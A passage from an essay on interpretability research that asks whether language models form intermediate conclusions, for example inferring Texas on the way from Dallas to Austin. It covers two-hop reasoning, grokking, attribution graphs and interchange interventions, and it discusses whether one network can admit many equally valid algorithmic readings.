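The limit on the number of steps is general. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve problems that require a sequence of steps that grows with the input. Working in parallel, as Brinkmann's model does, raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A model can exceed it by writing intermediate results into its own text, as Bechtel's network did with its lines.

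### Circuits that form late

In the tree task, all the premises are in the input, but Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) studied models that must combine facts stored in their weights. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them, like "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is Acme". Together, these imply the two-step fact that Ann's mother's employer is Acme. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on the single facts and many of the two-step facts, then tested it on two-step facts they had left out.

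The model soon fit its training examples almost perfectly but did badly on the test. The researchers kept training it. After roughly fifty times as many training steps as it had needed to fit the examples, it answered nearly all the test questions correctly. Researchers call such late success "grokking".

Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal states early in training and after much longer training. After the longer training, the lower layers use "Ann" and "mother" to look up Beth, and the upper layers use Beth and "employer" to look up Acme. The researchers tested this by replacing single internal states with states from other questions. Early in training, the state for Beth had hardly any influence on the answer. The model had apparently memorised "Ann, mother, employer" and the answer Acme as one item, and the second lookup formed only during the longer training.

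Yet Beth could be read from the middle layers even before the change. A researcher who only read the model's states at that point would have found the right intermediate conclusion in the right place, but would have been wrong to think the model used it. I know of no better illustration of why the causal test matters.

The proposed explanation for the switch is that memorising requires more storage than reasoning in two steps. The 40,000 facts allow about 800,000 two-step combinations. A model that memorises must store every combination it is trained on, while one that reasons in two steps needs only the single facts. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which slowly favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this, the switch came sooner when the training data contained more two-step facts per single fact.

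Even the fully trained model could not combine facts that it had learned only individually, however long the training went on. The second lookup takes place in the upper layers, so a fact has to be stored there to serve as a second step, and training stored it there only if some example required it. The model may correctly answer that Beth works at Acme when asked directly, but be unable to retrieve that fact when it reaches Beth through Ann.

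By Davies's criterion of a single causal state, this model has two pieces of knowledge where a logic program would have one. This duplication may help explain why editing a fact in a language model often fails to change the answers to questions that combine it with other facts, since the edit may reach only one copy. When Wang and colleagues made the lower and upper layers share their weights, so that there was only one store, the model generalised better. It also had no such trouble when comparing the attributes of two entities, where both lookups can happen in parallel in the same layers.

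Later work has mostly confirmed these findings and added conditions. Pan and colleagues report that Jiaran Ye and colleagues (2025) found three stages of training: quick memorisation, late success on familiar kinds of combination, and much slower progress on unfamiliar ones. The second reasoning step remained the bottleneck. When the late success appeared, the middle-layer states for the same intermediate entity became more similar across different questions. Other studies found that smaller starting weights and a stronger penalty on large weights make this change happen earlier. The data needed grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, although starting with easy examples reduces it considerably.

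Some models never get that far. In a 2025 study of arithmetic problems by Tianhe Lin and colleagues, also in the survey, models often treated subtraction as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. They did well when the premises came in a fixed order, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. Nolt's objection, made more than thirty years earlier, does hold for these models.

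### From small networks to large ones

These cases show that training can produce a network that reaches its answer through intermediate conclusions, and that researchers can find those conclusions and demonstrate that the answer depends on them. Brinkmann's tree-climbing network is a counterexample to the claim that networks cannot contain inference steps at all.

It is unclear how much the results from these small networks tell us about large language models. The researchers chose tasks for which they already knew a good algorithm and every statement that could occur. In the tree task, each node is a single token, so they knew exactly what to look for. Nobody has a list of the intermediate conclusions to probe for in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

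Training data also differs. Wang and colleagues could supply as many two-step facts as they liked. According to Pan and colleagues, Roman Abramov and colleagues (2025) found that natural text often contains too few of these facts to bring about the change from memorising to generalising, though adding artificial examples can make up the shortfall. The survey also cites evidence that in large-scale training this change happens at different times for different subjects. If so, a single model could work through both steps of a geography question but recall a memorised answer to a chemistry question.

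I therefore expect small networks to be most useful as a source of hypotheses. They show what a chain of inference looks like inside a transformer, with one step per layer or group of layers, and they suggest which interventions would reveal it. They also give specific reasons for doubt, such as facts stored twice, rules that lack conditions because training never required them, and intermediate conclusions that the network represents but doesn't use. Researchers would still have to test each pretrained model for such a chain, probably for one kind of question at a time.

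## Do language models form intermediate conclusions before answering?

A good language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A proof of this answer needs two premises, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both premises mention Texas, but neither the prompt nor the answer does. The model may have identified Texas first and then its capital. But Dallas and Austin also appear together in many texts, so the model may have gone straight from Dallas to Austin.

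Researchers call this a two-hop question. Texas is the "bridge entity", which the first fact leads to and the second starts from. Small transformers trained on invented facts can learn to look up a bridge entity and use it, but the researchers chose training data that rewarded this. Training on ordinary text rewards anything that helps predict the next word, including shortcuts.

### Early searches

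In 2023 Yifan Hou and colleagues tried to recover a model's whole line of reasoning, in the form of a tree, from its attention patterns. If a prompt lists the two facts about Texas among others, such as "Oakland is in California", the reasoning tree for "Austin" contains only those two facts, each at its proper step. They used one simple classifier to predict from the attention patterns which statements were in the tree, and another to predict where each one belonged. They tested this on GPT-2, which they had trained to find the k-th smallest number in a list, and on LLaMA, a larger model from Meta, which they gave short reasoning problems in English.

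The classifiers could recover the tree for most examples. According to Pan and colleagues, the models often worked layer by layer, with lower layers selecting the relevant statements and higher layers carrying out the reasoning steps. But the classifiers were probes, so they could not show that the answer depended on the tree.

In the Dallas question, the facts come from the model's weights, which makes the steps harder to find. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately. For the first, they measured whether the model's internal state promoted an intermediate answer, such as "Texas", more strongly when the prompt described it (as "the state containing Dallas" would) than when the prompt described something else (as "the state containing Oakland" would). For the second, they shifted the internal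 state towards the intermediate answer and checked whether the final answer moved closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names the intermediate answer outright.

They ran both tests on LLaMA-2 models with about 45,000 prompts. For some types of question, more than 80% of the prompts showed signs of both hops. On average, though, the evidence was strong for the first hop and moderate for the second, and only the first-hop evidence was stronger in larger models. The models often had the intermediate answer, the equivalent of Texas, in their activations without making full use of it.

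### When Texas arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where the two hops take place and why they fail. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. To exclude guesses, they removed any question that a model could still answer when part of the question was missing. For example, they would remove the Dallas question if the model answered "Austin" to "the capital of the state is" or to "the capital of Dallas is".

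Their main tool, Patchscopes, uses a model to generate text describing its internal states. The researcher copies the state for "Dallas" at some layer into a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. If the model fills the placeholder with "Texas" and a short description of it, the copied state contained information about Texas.

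Biran and colleagues could decode the linking entity at the end of the first description (the word "Dallas" in this example) in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. The final answer appeared at the last word of the prompt, usually in a later layer. In a LLaMA 2 model with 40 layers, the linking entity first appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17.

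They also examined questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. The linking entity was often present even then. In four of the six models, it appeared later than in successful cases, for example at layer 12 instead of layer 9 in a LLaMA 3 model with 32 layers. This could cause a failure if the layers that store state capitals have already run by the time Texas appears. But in the other two models, the linking entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so a late appearance can't explain every failure.

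Biran and colleagues then tried a repair called back-patching. They took the state for a word from a later layer, put it back at the same word in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. The layers in between ran again, this time with Texas already available. Depending on the model, this could correct up to 66% of the failures. This count is generous because it includes every question for which any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and some may have produced the right answer by luck. But back-patching gives the model no new facts, so the successes suggest that many failures came from the order in which the model carried out its steps.

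Other failures have different causes. Pan and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that a model may promote the linking entity so strongly that it outweighs the answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model would then say Texas. Yu and colleagues reduced such errors by letting lower layers reuse information from higher ones, which resembles back-patching.

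### Tracing Dallas to Austin

In these studies, researchers looked for a linking entity they had named in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead tried to trace whatever steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku took on a given prompt. They used attribution graphs, a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

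1. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's perceptrons. For Haiku, it had 30 million features. Each feature reads the running state at one layer and can write to all the layers after it.
2. For a single prompt, they replace the perceptrons with these features. They add a correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate and fix the attention patterns as they were in the original run.
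3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one:

   contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, as in the simple networks of the 1980s. Researchers remove the least influential features and connections, then group similar features by hand and label them.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both the Texas features and the capital-naming features activate features that promote "Austin". The graph therefore contains the intermediate conclusion, Texas, although nobody specified it in advance.

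A graph describes the replacement model, not the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed active, but the model's answer was no longer a capital.

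In the most telling experiment, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Swapping in places other than American states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly, perhaps because the later features normally take a state as input.

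### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas graph is one of these successes, and they warn that their published cases are a biased sample.

Part of the loss comes from the transcoder. The largest one for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Without corrections, the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model predicted the same next word as the original in only 50% of test cases. The corrections make the outputs match, but each is a block of numbers that nobody can interpret. In the graph for a prompt that requested malware in scrambled capitals, corrections covered nearly the whole prompt and hid where the model's refusal came from.

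The method also takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because B was the label of the correct option. It left out the one step an inspector would want to see, how the model had recognised the correct option, because that step was hidden in the attention patterns.

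The replacement may also reach the right answers through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a small network that computes a logical formula in two stages. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced its two-stage computation with a sum of one-stage computations. Training penalises each active feature but adds little penalty when a feature that is already active also writes to later layers, so it favours skipping the middle stage.

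This bias works against finding intermediate steps, so it gives no reason to doubt the Texas features, which also passed a test in the original model. It does cast some doubt on the direct connections from Dallas to Austin in the Dallas graph. Lindsey and colleagues interpret these as a shortcut that the model uses alongside the two-step route, but some of them could be artifacts of the transcoder. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for small open models, so researchers outside Anthropic can investigate such questions.

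### Answers that skip the middle

Other evidence for shortcuts doesn't depend on transcoders. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model can answer a two-hop question correctly simply because its training texts often mention the subject and the answer together. By their criteria, 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts, and the Dallas question would be too.

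They therefore searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only the 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. One type asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located, and another for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. They tested 41 models, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts individually, and only answers that it gave without writing down the linking entity.

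The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the linking entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Pan and colleagues report that removing the shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. Patchscopes also detected the linking entity more often for the types of question that models answered well, which suggests that they often failed on years because they never worked out the year.

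The figure for countries rests on only 166 of the 7,232 questions, those with a country as the linking entity. Nearly 7,000 have a year instead. Still, the gap is so wide that it would be a mistake to infer from the Dallas graph that a model reasons in steps about every subject.

Shortcuts also help explain why editing a fact in a model can fail to change answers that depend on that fact. If an engineer changes a model's weights so that it places Dallas in Oklahoma, a model that reasons in two steps should answer "Oklahoma City" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but one with a direct link from Dallas to Austin may still answer "Austin". Ju and colleagues (2024), whose work Pan and colleagues summarise, traced many such failures to units that link the first entity in a question directly to the last.

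Guo and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, gave models the relevant facts mixed with irrelevant ones. At first, the models guessed an answer that looked plausible. After further training on the task, they looked up the linking entity and then the answer.

### Sums without carrying

Arithmetic questions also have intermediate results, but models don't always compute the ones that people would. Some use rules of thumb, like the models that ignored the order of the numbers in a subtraction. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple detectors that each favour some answers, rather than a single procedure.

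Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model works along separate paths at the same time. One path uses only the last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5. Another uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. Combining these two results gives 95. At school, by contrast, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add the tens.

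When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98. The path for size still worked, but the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Both conclusions are true of the sum, and someone could use them to write a short proof that it equals 95 if the estimate of its size were precise enough. A model that uses separate paths can therefore still reason in steps, but the steps are harder to predict, so an inspector who probed only for the carried 1 might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

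Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several paths for almost every prompt they studied. This raises the same difficulty as the Inspector Clouseau example, where each of his two beliefs gave him enough reason to think that the butler was lying. If a model can reach "Austin" both directly and through Texas, removing Texas may leave the answer unchanged even though the model had been using it. Replacing Texas with California is a better test, because the two paths then lead to different answers.

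### The swap in newer models

In 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this kind of test to larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word and layer, they calculated a pattern of activations that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. These patterns let them see which unspoken words are active in a model's state and swap one for another. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

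They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the pattern for the linking entity, "spider", could change the answer only because that pattern already contains some of the pattern for the answer, "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two changes took effect. The change to the linking entity took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, as we would expect if the model computes the answer from the linking entity.

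They also separated what a model represents from what it uses. For 90 prompts, they built a probe for the linking entity without using the word patterns, then split it into a part that the word patterns could express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the word patterns in later layers. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little direct influence on the answer.

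When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word patterns from Sonnet 4.5 across many layers, its accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It could judge whether a text was positive or negative and find answers in a passage about as well as before. The removal hurt its performance on maths problems less when it could write out its steps.

The linking entity can also come from an image. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes experiments on a model that processes both images and words. The model was shown a Canadian flag and asked where that country's capital is, and it answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When the researchers changed the model's internal representation of the country but kept the same picture, it answered "Athens, Attica". Across 40 such cases, changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, but changing the capital as well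 gave better control.

### Why the number of layers matters

Because a layer can use only what earlier layers have written, the model must have Texas in its running state before it reaches the layers that can supply the capital. A third step, such as naming the river that runs through that capital, needs further layers after those. If each step takes at least d layers, a model with L layers can take no more than

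L / d

steps one after another before it has to produce a word.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It correctly answered 49 without writing the intermediate results, 21 and 42. Inside the model, all three numbers grew stronger together through the earlier layers. About 71% of the way through the layers, 21 became the strongest, followed by 42 about 8% further on and 49 in the last few layers. This is the same order as in a written calculation, although the steps overlap.

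Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which models needed a minimum number of layers to solve multi-hop tasks. They also cite a proof by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues (2025) that a transformer with enough layers can internally simulate a written chain of reasoning of a given length. So a transformer can take intermediate steps within one pass, but its number of layers limits how many.

A model can sometimes follow a longer chain by working in parallel. If a prompt contains all eight links of a chain, the model can join them in pairs, then join the pairs, finishing in three rounds instead of eight. It can't do this when each link is a separate fact in its weights, because it has to find Texas before it can look up that state's capital.

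Even meaningless extra tokens can also help. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed rows of dots or counting numbers between a question and its answer. With this filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 70% on questions about a letter in a name it first had to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.

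Dots seem to give a model more parallel computation but not more computational depth, contrary to what Pan and colleagues suggest about meaningless tokens. Each dot has its own column of states, but it carries no result back to the first layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps is still limited by the number of layers. If the model writes "Texas", the next word can use that result from the first layer onward, which is why written reasoning can involve a longer chain of steps.

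Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden values from the model's activations at the dots, which are meaningless to a reader. When the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. An automated procedure that was not given the correct values recovered the intermediate ones in 82% to 94% of cases, across four kinds of task and two models. For many wrong answers, the activations contained both numbers but not the sum, so the researchers could tell that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

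They also moved the states above the dots from one question to another. In questions that added a number to a single fact, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. The hidden values clearly affected the answer but seldom determined it.

### Separate states and traceable steps

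These models represent Texas with a separate internal state, at least in the prompts where researchers have looked for one. Researchers can replace it with the state for California, and the model still works through the rest of the question. The state is also reusable, as Davies's criterion for knowledge of a rule requires. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the internal state for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly. Across 16 such tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

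But "Texas" is a concept, while the line in the proof is a statement, "Dallas is in Texas". Features for Texas would presumably also be active for "the capital of the state north of Texas", where the model has to reach a different conclusion. The inspector has to infer what the model is using Texas for from the prompt and the surrounding features. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about the state's law and government, which has no obvious bearing on the question. So the models pass the test of separate states for some concepts, but the experiments do not show that they have a separate state for each statement.

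The evidence for traceable steps is better. Texas tends to appear after Dallas and before Austin, and changing it often changes the answer. The test also requires the answer to stay "Austin" when Dallas is changed to Oakland and Texas is held fixed. If the direct connections from Dallas to Austin are real, the model should fail this part at least slightly, because changing Dallas would remove some support for Austin. The California experiment suggests that this support is weak, because Dallas was still in the prompt when the model answered "Sacramento". But the researchers could choose how strongly to switch on the California features, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes.

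The failed swaps are harder to interpret. In the 30% of trials where Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not give the new answer, the models may have answered without using the linking entity, or the word patterns may have captured only part of it. To find out how a model reached a particular answer, an inspector therefore has to run the intervention on that prompt, and a negative result may still not settle the question.

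## Is there one correct reading of what a network computes?

Replacing Texas with California shows that a model used the name of a state on the way to one answer. To show that a network carries out a whole algorithm, researchers need such swaps to work for every step and for many pairs of inputs. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts how the output changes when someone swaps the matching internal states.

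### Swapping the state of the tank

Suppose the factory's alarm also needs power. The proposed algorithm has two steps. If the valve is open, the tank drains. If the tank drains and the power is on, the alarm sounds. Researchers choose the part of the network they think stands for "the tank drains". They run the network on a base input (valve closed, power on) and a source input (valve open, power off). The alarm is silent in both cases. Then they repeat the base run, but replace that part's values with those from the source run. According to the algorithm, the tank now drains and the power is on, so the alarm should sound.

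This swap is an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of inputs and calculate

interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree / all swaps.

The example has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs. If the chosen state has no effect, the network still agrees with the algorithm on 12 of them, because those swaps shouldn't change the output. That state therefore scores 75%, as does a state that carries only the final answer. As with probes, even a score of 100% would not distinguish "the tank drains" from "the valve is open" unless some input makes one true and the other false.

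A network can also answer every input correctly and still fail the test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that was correct on all four possible inputs but had an interchange-intervention accuracy of only 81.25%.

A matching state can be a combination of several units. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a network that takes in two pairs of objects and outputs yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find those two results in any group of units, but they did find them after rotating the space of activations, which means measuring along new directions that each combine several units. Smolensky's matrix for "John loves Mary" needs similar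 treatment. But once researchers can choose how to translate the activations, they may be able to find more than one algorithm.

### Forty-five thousand readings of six units

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed in several ways. One is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second is false. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check that either is true. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate conclusions, like the two proofs about the valve.

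The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every part of the network that could compute the function with the rest removed, and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its units as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching states in the network. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

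The 159 matches are a more serious problem than the number of circuits, because the matches passed the causal test, whereas a circuit that works alone may not be the one the full network uses. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the swapping method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

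Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models might also have fewer explanations, because they have to do many things with the same units. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests for a similar problem in three small language models, using two-hop questions such as one leading from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and copied in their activations from the first hop alone, which usually made the model favour "France" over "Paris". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units and found that a few units were often enough. Where the full group worked, two subsets with no units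 in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

These subsets may be compatible explanations. The units' effects mostly added up, so if each unit pushes the answer a little and four pushes are enough, different sets of four will work. Still, anyone who had found only one subset might have mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

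### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may translate activations in any reversible way, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, so the causal test rules out none of these algorithms. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation pattern that produces it. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.

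Roughly, the translation can work like a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the table can assign to each pattern the values the algorithm's variables would have. For each swap, it can also supply a pattern that makes the network give the predicted output. This works whether or not the network itself carries out the algorithm's steps, because the table already contains them.

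The experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names recur and then picks the right one. Using a flexible translation, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the translation must have supplied the algorithm.

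Even if a matching translation exists, researchers may not be able to find it. In the task with two pairs of objects, even the flexible translations scored only about 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. The researchers suspect that these translations were not powerful enough.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Researchers can train sparse autoencoders without proposing an algorithm, but the resulting features depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the most similar features from different runs and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions were close enough. Two runs shared 42% of their features on a model with 160 million weights and 30% on the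 eight-billion-weight Llama 3.

Even with nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise. Dictionaries trained with the penalty λ‖z‖₁ agreed with each other more often than dictionaries of a newer type, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

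Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement matters less than one would expect from the percentages. The features that recur from run to run account for most of a dictionary's ability to rebuild the activations and predict text. Those that don't recur have little effect individually, and they often come from a small group of directions that appears in every run but is split into different features each time. Smolensky's four numbers are ambiguous in the same way. An inspector who finds a feature for Texas can therefore train a second dictionary and check whether the feature reappears.

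A reading can also become inaccurate while the model is working. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B puzzles about stacking blocks in which unrelated words replaced the usual terms, so that "pick up" might become "attack". They used 15 such vocabularies and recorded the average activation pattern for each action as the model wrote its reasoning. Patterns for the same action under different names grew more similar, and the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The representation of an action therefore changes during a solution, at least on average over many solutions.

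The change also seems to improve accuracy. Inserting late patterns at an early stage raised it by up to ten percentage points for some vocabularies, though by less on average. In early layers even random patterns helped, perhaps by weakening the misleading ordinary meanings, but from about layer 20 the late patterns worked better. Because the patterns change, an inspector who had learned the one for "attack" from ordinary text could misread the model's state later in the puzzle. But the patterns converge, so the inspector could learn the new one.

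### Simple translations

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, these scored close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress. Another reason to prefer them is that a network's next layer can easily use information that a linear translation can extract. But researchers who allow only these translations may miss information stored in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that record the order of symbols in the size of their activations, although they knew of no confirmed nonlinear case in a large pretrained language model.

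*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple translations can also mislead. Suppose a language model correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone adds a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. If this unit is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the model's own number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, the two values add up to −3 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman".

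A rotation can treat this sum as a single variable. Copying the woman's sum into the sentence about the man raises the total by 4, and the rotation splits the increase equally, adding 2 along each of the two directions. The gender value becomes 0 and the number value becomes 1, so the model writes "are" after "the man". It looks as if gender controls the verb, but the unused unit only determined which way the researchers pushed the number value.

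The paper calls this a parasite feature and reports finding some in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The translations were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the example, changing the gender unit alone would expose the mistake, because the change would have no effect. In a real model, researchers would first have to separate the two directions.

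### Success on new inputs

Another reply is that a reading should also work on inputs that weren't used to find it. The flexible translations in the experiment with names failed this test. They had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tried them on names that had not appeared in training.

Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation mainly by how well it predicts. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the translation is very complicated, but they don't think this explains much. If a child really compares two pairs of objects by the algorithm described above, the same explanation should hold when arrows replace the faces. Similarly, a reading of the valve network should still work for stories about a reservoir or a leaking tank. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) in which linear translations helped predict how models would behave on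 new versions of a task.

This is probably the most useful of the replies, but it would not catch every false reading. The unused gender unit would also respond to "the uncle" and "the aunt", so the false reading based on it could work on new sentences too. An inspector needs to test new interventions as well as new inputs.

### Can several readings be true?

There may be no need to choose one reading. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any reading that works.

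Some readings differ only in detail. "The valve determines the alarm" leaves out the tank, but it conflicts with the longer reading only if someone adds that the valve acts directly. An engineer may not care about such omissions, but they matter to an inspector who wants to know whether the network used line 4 of the proof. The inspector can accept several readings, as long as they agree about line 4.

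### When does a network encode a theory?

A network could also match a set of logical statements, called a theory, without matching any particular algorithm. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) defines when a network matches a theory. The definition uses interpretations, which in the simplest case assign "true" or "false" to each basic statement. An interpretation that makes every statement in a theory true is called a model of that theory.

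1. Choose a mapping from each state of the network to a set of interpretations.
2. Let the network run, and note the states it settles into or keeps returning to.
3. Combine the interpretations for those states, by taking either all of them or only those they have in common.
4. If there is at least one interpretation left and all of them make the theory true, the network is a "neural model" of the theory.
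5. If they are also enough to determine exactly what follows from the theory, the network is a "semantic encoding" of it.

If we keep the valve unit on in the three-unit valve network from the start of this report, all three units end up on. If each unit stands for its own statement, the only interpretation is that the valve is open, the tank drains and the alarm sounds. The three premises can all be true only in this case, so the network encodes them.

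A network that never settles can also encode a theory. In one of the paper's examples, two units keep switching on and off together. If they stand for "the valve is open" and "the tank drains", the network encodes the theory that these statements are either both true or both false.

But the definition concerns the states a network ends in, not how it reaches them. Suppose we remove the connections from the valve network and give each unit a bias that keeps it on. The network still ends with all three units on, so it encodes the same premises, although the tank unit no longer affects the alarm unit. A semantic encoding can therefore give the right conclusions without containing any inference steps.

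The choice of mapping also matters here. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that with no restrictions, a network with one stable state can encode any theory, because someone can map that state to all the theory's models. Requiring one unit per basic statement prevents this, but then no finite network can encode a theory about infinitely many things. They also define a looser mapping in which patterns over several units represent the statements. They ask only that the mapping preserve some of the logic's structure, and do not impose one restriction for every case.

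### Do symbolic programs escape?

Philosophers raised the same problem about ordinary computers. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any physical system can be described as carrying out any simple computation. Suppose a computation alternates between states A and B. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states, so if we call the first one A, the second B, the third A, and so on, the rock goes through the same sequence as the computation. John Searle similarly argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was, under some description, running the word processor WordStar.

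If this is right, a logic program has no single correct reading either. The chip that checks the valve proof contains only voltages, and an observer with a contrived enough mapping could read them as a game of chess.

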